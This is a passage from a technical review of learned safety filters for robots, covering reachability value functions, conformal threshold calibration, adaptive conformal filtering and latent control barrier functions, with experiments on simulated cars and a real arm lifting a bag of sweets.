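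Nakamura and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9999, so discounting barely matters for a hazard a few seconds away. But training corrects errors slowly when the factor is so close to 1. The wrong guess for the slow lift, which took eight updates to turn positive at 0.9, would take about 8,100 at 0.9999. According to *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Fisac and colleagues' method therefore starts training with a lower factor and raises it towards 1.

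Other researchers have looked for a discount that preserves the value's sign. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) object that earlier formulas obtained their contraction by changing what the value means. Their own formula discounts each future margin directly, by how far ahead it is. On the doomed path, the value $k$ steps before the spill would then be $-0.9^k$, which is negative for every $k$. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) achieves something similar for robots that must reach a goal as well as avoid a hazard. Its boundary between success and failure is the same for every discount rate.

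A correct sign isn't enough for a learned filter, however. Fifty steps before the spill, the value is $-0.9^{50}$, or about −0.005, and a small error in a neural network could make it positive. Over an unlimited horizon, margins discounted ever more heavily approach zero, so every state from which the robot can stay safe forever has a value of exactly zero. A filter with a threshold even slightly above zero would reject all of these states. Fisac and colleagues' formula distorts the values but leaves a usable gap between a comfortably safe state and a doomed one, at least for dangers that are close compared with the horizon set by the discount.

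### Learning the values in imagined rollouts

Five states fit in a table. A latent state of several hundred numbers doesn't, so a neural network has to approximate the value function, and reinforcement learning trains it. The network, called the critic, estimates $Q(z,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $z$ and making the best effort from then on. In each imagined step, the safety policy proposes an action, the latent dynamics predict the next latent state $z'$, and the margin function scores the present one. Training then moves the critic's estimate towards

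$$y = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ Q(z', \pi^{\text{safe}}(z'))\bigr\}.$$

This is the discounted equation with the critic's estimate in place of the unknown value. A robot with only a few possible actions can score them all and pick the best. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a second network, the actor, learns to output the action that the critic scores highest. The world model stays frozen during training, and the trained actor is the safety policy. The actor learns how to rescue a tipping bag by trial and error inside the world model, so nobody has to demonstrate it.

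Nakamura and colleagues start each rollout by encoding an observation drawn at random from their recordings. An arbitrary latent vector would be unsuitable because most combinations of its several hundred numbers don't correspond to any scene a camera could record. The latent dynamics model hasn't learned what follows such vectors, so the value function would learn from meaningless predictions.

Rollouts in the driving test stop after 25 steps to keep them from drifting, but the filter can still detect hazards further ahead. The critic's estimate at the end of each rollout accounts for what would happen afterward, and other rollouts starting from similar states improve that estimate. A chain of short rollouts can therefore carry information about a spill back to earlier states, provided the recordings cover the states in between.

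Each update carries that knowledge back by only one step, so it spreads slowly. In the toy example, starting from the margins, the first update makes tipping negative but leaves the fast lift at +0.24, and only the second shows that the fast lift is doomed. Chen and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated humanoid robot that random disturbances pushed off balance. They compared the warning time from each learned value function with the longest possible. One-step learning with Fisac and colleagues' discount gave 22% of the longest possible warning time and classified 49% of the doomed states as safe. Their own method, which uses the worst margin over a random number of future steps (100 on average) before relying on the critic, gave almost 100% and missed 0.2% of the doomed states.

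The slow spread of information was the main cause, since a one-step version without that discount reached only 26%. When people threw balls at a real humanoid robot, the original one-step method achieved 14% of the possible warning time and the new one 74%. Chen and colleagues evaluated a fixed walking policy rather than the best actions available to the robot, and they used no world model. Still, latent safety filters learn from the same one-step equation, so they may also warn too late.

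A safety filter must also be accurate wherever a poor task policy might take the robot, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning policy needs good estimates only for the states it reaches. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore used extra starting states near the boundary of the permitted region when they trained a value function for a simulated racing car. Because the car had only five state variables, they could compare the learned function with an exact calculation on a grid. The function wrongly classified states as safe at a rate of 1.45%, or 0.22% when its inputs described the car's position relative to the track. It wrongly classified states as unsafe at a rate of about 6% in both cases. These errors came from the learning alone, since the simulator's physics were exact.

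When a world model predicts several possible outcomes, $V(z')$ is uncertain, so Nakamura and colleagues average it over those outcomes. Suppose a lift has a 90% chance of ending well, with a value of 0.8, and a 10% chance of causing a spill, with a value of −1. The average is 0.62, which would pass a threshold of 0.4 despite the risk of a spill. The researchers mention taking the worst of several samples as a more cautious option.

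### The switch and its threshold

If the values were exact, a threshold of $\epsilon = 0$ would be enough for switching between the task policy and the safety policy. Nakamura and colleagues set the threshold to 0.4 for a simulated arm and 0.3 for a real one to allow for numerical errors and delays. They give no rule for choosing it.

A positive threshold also recovers some of the early warning lost to the discount. On the doomed path with $\gamma = 0.9$, a threshold of 0.3 would stop the robot from entering up to 15 steps before the spill, instead of nine. But it also rules out safe states whose values lie between 0 and 0.3, which leaves the robot less freedom to work.

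Once the filter switches to the safety policy, that policy takes the most protective action it can find, regardless of the robot's task. If the task policy keeps steering the robot towards the boundary, control alternates between the two policies and the robot jerks. Rao and colleagues consider this especially undesirable when a person is controlling the robot. A different rule is needed to correct the robot's actions more smoothly.

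### A simulated car with a known answer

To measure how much accuracy a filter loses by working from images, Nakamura and colleagues chose a problem that needs no latent state. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. Every 0.05 seconds it can turn left, turn right or go straight. Its state is just a position and a heading, so a grid calculation gives the exact unsafe set.

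The unsafe set is larger than the obstacle because the car needs room to turn. At its maximum turning rate of 1.25 radians per second, the car drives in a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres. If it is heading straight for the middle of the obstacle, it has to start turning at least 1.02 metres from the centre, which is at least about half a second before it would hit the edge. At 0.05 seconds per step, that is 10 or 11 steps, well within the 25 steps of an imagined rollout.

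The latent filter received only the car's heading and a 128-by-128-pixel image. Its world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. For comparison, the researchers trained a second value function in the same way but gave it the true state, dynamics and margin. If the latent version performs worse, the difference should come from its learned world model and margin function. The table gives shares of all the states tested.

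| Value function | Safe, judged safe | Unsafe, judged safe | Safe, judged unsafe | Unsafe, judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the true state | 77.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 20.9% |
| With the latent state | 75.9% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 21.7% |

The $F_1$ score, which combines missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.984 for the latent version and 0.987 for the version with the true state. These scores measure how well each function detects *safe* states, which are the large majority. For detecting unsafe states, the scores from the same table are about 0.95 and 0.96. Both gaps are small, and the kind of error matters more. The latent version judged about 1% of the unsafe states to be safe, compared with 5% for the version with the true state, but it raised more false alarms.

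The two safety policies also performed similarly. From 250 starting states in which an exact controller could avoid the obstacle, the policy with the true state kept the car safe in 246 cases and the latent safety policy in 240. Reinforcement learning therefore failed in four avoidable cases even with perfect information, and working from images added six more failures.

The researchers also trained a world model on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. This error is inconvenient but harmless, because the recordings left out a way to escape. Leaving out collisions would have been more dangerous.

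### Blocks that may tilt but not fall

The simulated task with the green block and the two red ones shows the difference between the failure set and the unsafe set. In one recorded sequence of 28 steps, the arm hit the red blocks hard about halfway through. The value function turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, but the margin function turned negative only at step 28, when they lay flat.

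The task policy was a Dreamer agent trained with a reward for lifting the green block and a penalty for toppling a red one. It toppled a block in 36% of runs, so it had apparently learned to accept the penalty. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, a method from constrained reinforcement learning. SQRL's critic estimates the risk of a future violation, giving less weight to later ones, and a filter overrides the task policy when that risk exceeds a limit. Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier. Each method ran from 50 random arrangements of the blocks.

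| Method | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter reduced the number of runs with a fallen block from 18 to 10 without preventing any lifts. SQRL with the stricter limit had almost as few such runs, 11, but largely because it stopped the arm from finishing. The difference may arise because a filter that learns from margins receives a signal from near misses as well as from falls, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

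If the latent filter had no effect, a gap as large as 18 against 10 would still appear in about one in eight comparisons. The paper also concludes that its method is less sensitive to its settings than the alternatives. The table shows that SQRL is sensitive, using results for two limits, but it reports only one threshold for the latent filter, so the two methods' sensitivity can't be compared.

### The bag of sweets

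Nakamura and colleagues first let a person steer the real arm with a virtual-reality controller. Without the filter, the person could grip the open bag by its closed end, pull up sharply and scatter the Skittles over the table. With the filter on, the safety policy took over during the same movement and the Skittles stayed in the bag. When the person swung the bag from side to side by its closed end, the filter slowed the motion but didn't stop it. When the person lifted the bag by its open end, the filter never intervened. A ban on fast movements, or on touching the closed end, would not have produced all three results.

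The researchers then replaced the person with two policies trained on demonstrations. The weak policy was trained on the recordings with the sealed bag, which could not spill, so it lifted the bag by the closed end. The strong policy was trained on 100 careful lifts by the middle of the bag. Each policy ran 15 times with the filter and 15 times without, not counting attempts in which the gripper missed the bag. A single Skittle outside the bag counted as a spill.

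Without the filter, the weak policy spilled in 73.4% of its runs (11 runs), often losing about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 26.4% (4 runs). Chance alone would produce such a drop in fewer than one in thirty such comparisons. The remaining spills were also small. Three were a single Skittle each, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. Yes-or-no labels do little to train the filter to keep spills small, but even a late override presumably stops the lift before the bag empties.

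The strong policy lifted the bag in all 30 runs, spilling one Skittle in the 15 runs without the filter and one in the 15 with it. The successful lifts matter because a filter could prevent every spill by blocking every lift. The experiments applied the same filter, without retraining, to a person and two policies.

### Other bags

The recordings contained only red Skittles bags on a wooden table. To test the filter under other conditions, the researchers switched it on and had the arm replay a recorded motion known to cause a spill. With a green bag, a purple bag, and a red bag on a black cloth, the filter intervened at about the same point as before and nothing spilled.

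The filter failed with M&M's. It let the arm lift all three kinds tried, and sweets fell from the Classic and Peanut bags. With the Classic bag, the filter started to override the motion before the spill, but too late to prevent it.

Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model's pretrained encoder and its latent dynamics generalise differently. A visualisation of the encoder's features suggests that they are similar for bags of any colour, so a green Skittles bag is nearly the same latent state as a red one. This helps with Skittles, because the bags also behave alike. M&M's bags are stiffer and feel more like paper, and their contents weigh a different amount. The latent dynamics had been learned from only one kind of bag, so they had no basis for predicting how another kind would move. The similar features make the mistake harder to notice, because the filter then applies dynamics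 learned from Skittles bags to a bag that tips differently.

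## Setting the filter's threshold from data

A threshold of zero works only if the safety value function is exact. A learned function makes errors, and near the boundary even a small error can flip the sign of its estimate. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. A doomed state with a true value of −0.05 then gets a positive estimate about 40% of the time, and a filter with a threshold of zero lets the robot enter it. With a threshold of 0.3, this happens about 4% of the time. But nobody knows the real error distribution of a learned function, so researchers have mostly set the threshold by trial and error.

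Kim and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for every filter in their wax experiment. *When World Models Lie* used 0.2 on a real arm and 0.15 on a simulated one, where the threshold was tuned to balance safety against performance. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) chose 0.1 for one simulated car and 0.01 for another, because an ordinary filter seemed to strike the best balance at those values. These thresholds can't be compared, since each value function has its own scale. For the first car, the values ran from −7.5 to 27.5, so 0.1 was about 0.3% of the range. Users also can't tell from any of these thresholds what share of hazards will get through.

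### Conformal calibration

In conformal calibration, the engineer chooses how often the filter may miss a hazard, then uses held-out examples to set the threshold. A hazard here is an action from which the fallback can't recover. The method needs a score that is higher for more dangerous actions, such as the negated safety value of the predicted next state. Mootz and colleagues proceed as follows.

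1. Finish training the encoder and the danger score, and change neither afterwards.
2. Collect $n$ hazards that played no part in the training, and score each one.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The hazards that look most harmless come first.
4. Choose a tolerated miss rate $d$ and compute $k = \lfloor d(n+1) \rfloor$, rounding down.
5. Take the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, and refuse every action that scores at or above it.

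They had 598 hazards and tolerated a miss rate of 2%, which gives

$$k = \lfloor 0.02 \times 599 \rfloor = \lfloor 11.98 \rfloor = 11.$$

The threshold is therefore the 11th smallest score. If no two scores are equal, ten of the 598 hazards score lower, so the filter would have let those ten pass.

The rule assumes that the next hazard comes from the same source as the 598, so that the order of all 599 carries no information. Statisticians call such examples exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The filter misses the new hazard only if its score lands in one of the lowest 11 places, which has a probability of 11/599, or 1.8%. This probability doesn't depend on how good the score is or what its errors look like. When Mootz and colleagues tried three filters on fresh hazards, the filters accepted between 1.8% and 2.1% of them.

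The rule also sets a minimum number of hazards. Because $k$ must be at least 1, $n$ must be at least $1/d - 1$, which is 49 for a miss rate of 2% and 999 for 0.1%. At the 2% rate, with exactly 49 hazards, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, so one mislabelled example can lower it. With 48, $k$ rounds down to zero, and only a filter that refuses everything would satisfy the bound. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 spills, so even the 2% rate would have taken about a third of them away from training.

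### One score per run

The frames of a single run are not exchangeable with those of other runs, because each frame resembles the one before it. If 50 failed runs with 20 dangerous frames each were treated as 1,000 separate examples, a miss rate of 2% would give $k = 20$, and all 20 of the lowest scores might come from one odd run. The usual remedy is to calibrate over whole trajectories, with one score per run.

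Kim and colleagues did this for the arm that pours from an opaque bottle. They recorded 50 spills and identified the sequence of actions that caused each one. Each run's score was the highest failure probability that the world model predicted during that sequence. They tolerated a miss rate of 12%, so $k = \lfloor 0.12 \times 51 \rfloor = 6$, and the sixth-lowest score became the threshold. The threshold was 0.02 for a world model with only a camera and 0.24 for one that also had a touch sensor, so a single hand-picked value would not have suited both. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter let 7 spills through, a rate of 14%. Chance could easily explain the difference from the 12% target.

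Mootz and colleagues drew one hazard at random from each of 598 episodes. To see how much the draw mattered, they repeated it 200 times. One of their filters refused between 26% and 34% of safe actions in most draws.

Feldman and colleagues likewise keep one error state per failed run, and they show how to choose the miss rate. The chance that a run fails without a warning is at most the miss rate times the share of runs that fail. For their hardware test, they wanted at most 5% of runs to fail without a warning. Since 52 of 100 simulated flights had failed, they set the miss rate to 0.05/0.52, or 9.6%.

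### What the guarantee covers

The 2% is an average over all the sets of hazards that the engineer might have collected. Any one set gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too lax. If the hazards are independent, a threshold set from 598 of them has a true miss rate above 2% in about one case in three, though rarely by much. A threshold set from 49 hazards has an 8% chance of a true miss rate above 5%. Collecting more hazards therefore makes the threshold more dependable, even at the same nominal miss rate.

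It is also an average over kinds of hazard, weighted by how many of each the engineer collected. If 2% of the calibration hazards involve torn bags, the filter can miss every torn bag and still meet its target. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left it to future work to extend the bound to the actions that a planner proposes.

Nor does a 2% miss rate mean that 98% of working days pass without an accident. It applies to each hazardous proposal separately. If a task policy makes 50 independent hazardous proposals, the chance that at least one passes is

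$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

An arm that acts 15 times a second can make 50 proposals in just over three seconds. Successive proposals are usually similar, so the real chance of a miss may be lower, but this isn't guaranteed. To keep that chance at 2% over 50 independent proposals, the filter would need a miss rate of about 0.04% per proposal, and the engineer would need about 2,500 hazards to calibrate it.

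The guarantee does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. A random danger score would also satisfy it at a miss rate of 2%, by refusing about 98% of all actions. A filter that Mootz and colleagues built on an ordinary world model refused 4% of safe actions at a miss rate of 20%, 30% at a miss rate of 2%, and 67% at 0.2%. How steeply the share of safe actions refused rises as the miss rate falls depends on what the latent state contains. Refusing a hazardous action also helps only if the fallback works, which Mootz and colleagues assume in their proof.

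### How the filter changes its own test conditions

Exchangeability requires the hazards met in use to resemble those in the calibration set, which engineers usually collect with the filter switched off. Once the filter is on, it stops the arm halfway through a bad lift and leaves the bag hanging at an angle that the task policy never produced on its own. The policy's next proposal starts from that position, and the calibration data provide no evidence about whether the danger score ranks such proposals correctly.

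Feldman and colleagues' quadcopter had this problem when it hit the corners of obstacles after they had closed off the suspect region. Their better-performing version keeps the original policy running until the first warning, so conditions up to that point match those of the calibration. Kim and colleagues ended each pouring trial at the first override or spill, so their 14% measures the filter only while its assumption holds. What happens after an override remains untested.

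A mismatch can raise the miss rate substantially. Feldman and colleagues derive a limit of about $2v - v^2$ on the increase, where $v$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. With $v = 0.1$, the miss rate can rise by up to 19 percentage points, so a nominal 2% could become 21%. Collecting new hazards with the filter on and calibrating again would help, but the new threshold would change the robot's behaviour again. *When World Models Lie* lists the same problem as a limitation when the calibration set lacks recovery actions.

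### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does without exchangeability. At each step the method makes a prediction with a margin for error, observes the outcome, and widens or narrows the next margin accordingly. It takes the margin from past errors, as the value that a share $1 - d_t$ of them stayed below. The working level $d_t$ changes by the rule

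$$d_{t+1} = d_t + \lambda\,(d - \text{err}_t),$$

where $d$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 if it did not. With $d = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each error lowers the working level by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is an error.

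Once the working level falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and no further error can occur until it recovers. Errors therefore can't outrun the target for long, whatever the data look like. After $T$ steps,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - d\right| \le \frac{\max\{d_1,\,1-d_1\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

With the numbers above and a starting level of 0.2, the right-hand side is $17/T$. After 1,000 steps, the error rate must lie between 18.3% and 21.7%. After 100 steps, it may be anywhere from 3% to 37%. For the first 21 steps, the bound allows any error rate.

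A bound on the long-run average error rate also allows errors to come all at once. Suppose 80 steps pass without an error, so the working level climbs from 0.2 to 1.0 and the margin shrinks to almost nothing. Then 25 errors in a row can follow before the level returns to zero. The error rate over the 105 steps is 24%, which the bound permits. On an arm that takes 15 steps a second, those 25 errors last 1.7 seconds, long enough to empty a bag. Because the margin narrows during error-free stretches, it may be thinnest when trouble starts.

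### ACoFi

Huriot and colleagues built this rule into a latent safety filter, which they call Adaptive Conformal Filtering or ACoFi. The critic first estimates $Q(z_t,a_t)$, the safety value of the action. After the robot has acted, the encoder processes the new camera image, and the filter computes the critic's training target, $R_t$, from this real observation instead of an imagined one. The error that matters is over-optimism, $\max\{Q(z_t,a_t) - R_t,\,0\}$, and the margin $q_t$ comes from the past record of it. The task policy's action passes if

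$$Q(z_t,a^{\text{task}}_t) \ge q_t + \gamma\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t),$$

and otherwise the safety policy takes over. With $q_t = 0$ and $\gamma$ close to 1, this is almost the ordinary fixed threshold $\epsilon$.

ACoFi needs no hazards for calibration and no labels during operation, which is an advantage where failures do serious damage, but its guarantee is weaker. In the long run, task actions lead to a learned value below $\epsilon$ in at most a share $d$ of all steps. Those steps include the ones taken by the safety policy, so the rate among the task policy's own steps can be higher. The guarantee also covers the learned value, not actual failures. If the critic and its target make the same mistake, the over-optimism score stays low. This weakness matters most when the world model is wrong.

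In the first test, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, which its controller ignored. The world model was a DINO-WM trained on steady driving. In three of the four test conditions, the researchers added random disturbances to the speed, the steering or both. They set $d = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ and ran each method 16 times per condition. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of roughly 600, on which the learned value was at or below $\epsilon$.

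| Condition | Task policy alone | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Every run reached all five goals, but ACoFi used the safety policy for 22 to 26 steps per run, while the fixed filter used it for only 10 to 18. A fixed filter with a higher threshold might have done as well, but the researchers report results only for a threshold of 0.1. They also don't report how often the car hit an obstacle.

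The second test is better evidence that adaptation itself helps. A car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tasks, had to drive to one goal after another among fixed and movable obstacles. The task policy was a Dreamer agent, and each method had 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Method | Steps with a negative learned value | Steps under the safety policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
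| Task policy alone | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold, 0.01 | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, $d = 0.5$ | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, $d = 0.4$ | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, $d = 0.3$ | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, $d = 0.2$ | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, $d = 0.1$ | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

Here ACoFi intervened about as often as the fixed filter but had between 61% and 86% fewer steps with a negative value, so its interventions must have been better timed. The target $d$ predicts the result poorly: at $d = 0.5$, the learned value was negative on only 5.4% of steps. Huriot and colleagues stress that ACoFi reached at most about 30% fewer goals than the fixed filter. But with either filter, the car averaged at most 1.32 goals per run, compared with almost six without a filter.

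## Correcting actions smoothly with a learned control barrier function

A switching filter replaces a rejected action with one from the safety policy, which ignores the task. When the task is to lift an open bag of sweets, the safest action is often to keep the bag on the table. If the task policy tries the same lift again, the filter blocks it again and the robot stalls. *Physical AI* lists rules for returning control to the task policy as one of the requirements for safe switching.

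A gentler filter intervenes earlier but changes the action less. It must measure how much each possible action would reduce the safety margin, and control engineers use a control barrier function for this.

### A limit on how fast safety may fall

A control barrier function $B$ is positive in a safe region of the latent space and never positive in the failure set. From every state $z$ in the safe region, at least one action must lead to a next state $z'$ with

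$$B(z') \ge (1-c)\,B(z),$$

where $c$ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot may therefore lose at most a share $c$ of its remaining safety in one step. If it always obeys this limit, the value after $t$ steps is at least $(1-c)^t B(z_0)$, which is still positive. The robot can creep towards the boundary but can't cross it.

The filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a \left\| a - a^{\text{task}}_t \right\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(z') \ge (1-c)\,B(z_t).$$

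Suppose $B(z_t) = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$. Then $B(z_{t+1})$ must be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The filter compares three actions.

| Action | Next value of $B$ | Distance from the proposed action | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lift (proposed) | 0.10 | 0 | No |
| Slower lift | 0.42 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Setting the bag down (safety policy) | 0.60 | 1.0 | Yes |

The filter selects the slower lift. A switching filter with a threshold of zero would allow the fast lift, and one with a threshold of 0.3 would make the robot set the bag down. Under the barrier condition, the value takes at least eight steps to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The fast lift would have lowered it that far in one step.

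The hard part is finding a valid $B$. The exact safety value function qualifies, because from every safe state some action keeps the value from falling. Latent filters already include a learned approximation of that function that could be reused as a barrier, but Nakamura and colleagues show in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that it works poorly as one, for two reasons.

### Why a classifier makes a poor barrier

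Using a classifier as the margin function can make the barrier filter behave like a switch. The classifier's scores don't measure distance from failure, so they can stay near 1 throughout the safe region and drop abruptly to −1 at its edge. The value function inherits this drop. Suppose every action available now leads to a value of 0.95. All of them pass the barrier condition, including the bad lift, so the filter changes nothing. One step later, the lift would lead to −0.9, and only a drastic correction passes.

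Nakamura and colleagues checked this on a simulated car, where they could compute the value function on a grid with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. All the sampled actions received similarly high values when the margin was a classifier, but about half scored visibly lower when it was smooth, so poor reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

They also proved a theorem about smoothness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest rate at which it changes. If it is 2, for example, the function's values at two states a distance of 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2. Let $L_\ell$ be the constant of the margin function and $L_V$ that of the discounted value function. Let $L_f$ be the constant of the dynamics, so that one step under the same action stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor of $L_f$. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

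$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}.$$

The proof compares two states a distance $d$ apart. Their values differ by at most $L_\ell d$ where the present margin determines the minimum in the discounted Bellman equation, and by at most $(1-\gamma)L_\ell d + \gamma L_f L_V d$ where the successor's value does. Since $L_V$ is the smallest Lipschitz constant for the value function, this gives $L_V \le (1-\gamma)L_\ell + \gamma L_f L_V$. Solving for $L_V$ gives the fraction in the theorem.

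The paper concludes that smooth value functions require smooth margins, but the theorem doesn't prove this. It only gives an upper bound, which shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value function but doesn't rule out a smooth value function with a steep margin. The condition $\gamma L_f < 1$ is also strict. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiments, $L_f$ must stay below about 1.005, so the distance between neighbouring states can grow by only about 0.5% per step. A bag that holds or slips depending on a millimetre's difference in grip breaks this condition. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in latent spaces, particularly when there is contact, and use the theorem mainly as a reason to try smoothing the margin.

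### Why the critic misjudges the task policy

The second reason is that the critic trains mostly on cautious behaviour, because the safety policy usually chooses the actions in the imagined rollouts. These rollouts may never include the arm grasping the bag. At run time, the filter uses the critic to score actions close to the task policy's, for which the critic has little or no training data. A switching filter also has to score the proposed action, but it only checks whether the score clears a threshold. A barrier filter compares many similar actions, so errors in their ranking matter more.

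### The two remedies

Nakamura and colleagues call their corrected filter LatentCBF. To smooth the margin, they borrowed a technique from Wasserstein GANs, a family of image generators that learn from a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. The new loss for the margin function is

$$\lambda_{\text{W}}\Bigl(\operatorname{mean}\,\ell(z^-) - \operatorname{mean}\,\ell(z^+)\Bigr) + \lambda_{\text{gp}}\operatorname{mean}\bigl(\|\nabla \ell(\hat z)\| - \beta\bigr)^2 + \lambda_{\text{sign}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\delta=0}.$$

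The first term pushes the scores of failed states $z^-$ down and those of safe states $z^+$ up. The second term, a gradient penalty, keeps the slope of the score close to a chosen value $\beta$ at random points $\hat z$ on straight lines between a safe latent state and a failed one. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither term, so the last term, the earlier hinge loss with $\delta = 0$, is needed to determine where the score crosses zero. The method uses the same yes-or-no labels as before, but it requires choosing $\beta$ and balancing the three weights $\lambda$.

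The task policy chooses the actions in half of the imagined rollouts used to train the critic. In those rollouts, the training target is also computed using the task policy's next action. This probably makes the critic rate task actions as less safe, since the target doesn't include a corrective action one step later.

LatentCBF is less flexible than the original switching filter, which worked with a person and two different policies without retraining. The builder must have the task policy before training LatentCBF, and the method assumes that this policy doesn't change, so a new task policy may require new training.

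At run time, the critic's scores replace $B$. An action passes if

$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ (1-c)\bigl(Q(z,\pi^{\text{safe}}(z)) - \epsilon\bigr).$$

The safety policy's own action always passes if its score is at least $\epsilon$, so the filter can then fall back on it. Finding the passing action closest to the task policy's proposal is harder, because a world model gives no simple formula for the effect of an action. On the real arm, the filter generates 7,600 candidates. Some mix the task policy's action with the safety policy's, while others shrink parts of either action towards zero or vary the movement along one axis. The filter takes the passing candidate closest to the proposal, or the safety policy's action if none passes. The critic scores all 7,600 in about 10 milliseconds. Predicting each next state with the world model instead took 115 milliseconds for 30 candidates and ran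 out of memory at 50.

### Results with the simulated car

The car had to drive past two round obstacles using camera images and its heading. Its task policy was trained on safe and unsafe demonstrations and avoided collisions in only 41% of runs. Nakamura and colleagues ran each filter 100 times. Whenever a filter changed the turn rate, which could range from −2 to 2, they recorded the size of the change.

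| Filter | Margin function | Average change | Runs without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Classifier | 1.5 | 97% |
| Switch | Smooth | 2.0 | 100% |
| Barrier | Classifier | 1.3 | 97% |
| Barrier | Smooth | 1.1 | 100% |

The paper highlights a 45% reduction in the average correction, from 2.0 to 1.1, but this is relative to the switch with the smooth margin, which made the largest corrections. Compared with the ordinary switch, the reduction is 27%. The average also covers only the steps on which a filter intervened, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. A barrier filter that makes smaller corrections on more steps could change the drive as much overall.

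The gradient penalty smoothed the margin, and the largest change in a single step fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. The penalty also made $c$ a usable setting. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.3 increased the average change from 1.1 to 1.3 with the smooth margin but made no difference with the classifier. The smooth margin raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more failures, scoring about 7% of the failed states as safe, compared with about 5% for the classifier. The $F_1$ score counts the detection of safe states, so it improved from 0.981 to 0.991 despite the extra missed failures.

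### Results with the real arm

On the Franka arm, Nakamura and colleagues first replayed a fixed diagonal lift of a bag held by its closed end. Without a filter, this motion always spilled the sweets. The switch let the arm move very little in any direction. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion and kept the sideways part, so the arm slid the bag along the table. A version of LatentCBF whose critic had not been trained on the task policy's actions moved the arm erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials.

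They then used a task policy trained on 215 demonstrations, some with a good grasp and some with a bad one. They tested each filter in 20 runs from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the policy caused a spill in every run from one position, in 17 of 20 from another and in none from the third.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 0 | 23 |
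| Switch, smooth margin | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| Barrier, classifier margin | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| Barrier, smooth margin (LatentCBF) | 0 | 12 | 48 |

The switch prevented every spill but did not increase the total number of safe lifts. The barrier with a classifier margin did no better, so the barrier condition alone wasn't enough. LatentCBF more than doubled the number of safe lifts. From the position that always led to a spill, it lifted the bag safely in all 20 runs, compared with 2 for the switch. Even with no spills in 60 runs, the true spill rate could be as high as about 5%.

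All 12 stalls with LatentCBF happened in runs from the mixed starting position. Nakamura and colleagues attribute them to corrections that moved the arm into situations missing from the task policy's demonstrations. The filter kept the bag safe there, but the task policy had not learned how to continue. Even gentle corrections can therefore take a robot into situations its task policy can't handle.

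### Choosing how strict the limit should be

A larger experiment shows the effect of $c$ more clearly, although it uses no images. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) compresses an arm's joint angles and hand position into seven numbers and plans motions in that space. The barrier corrects each planned step by moving it along the gradient of $B$, and an exact geometric check then tests for collisions. The results below are for one fixed obstacle, with 500 plans per setting.

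| $c$ | Steps corrected | Target reached | No collision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.05 | 67.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% |
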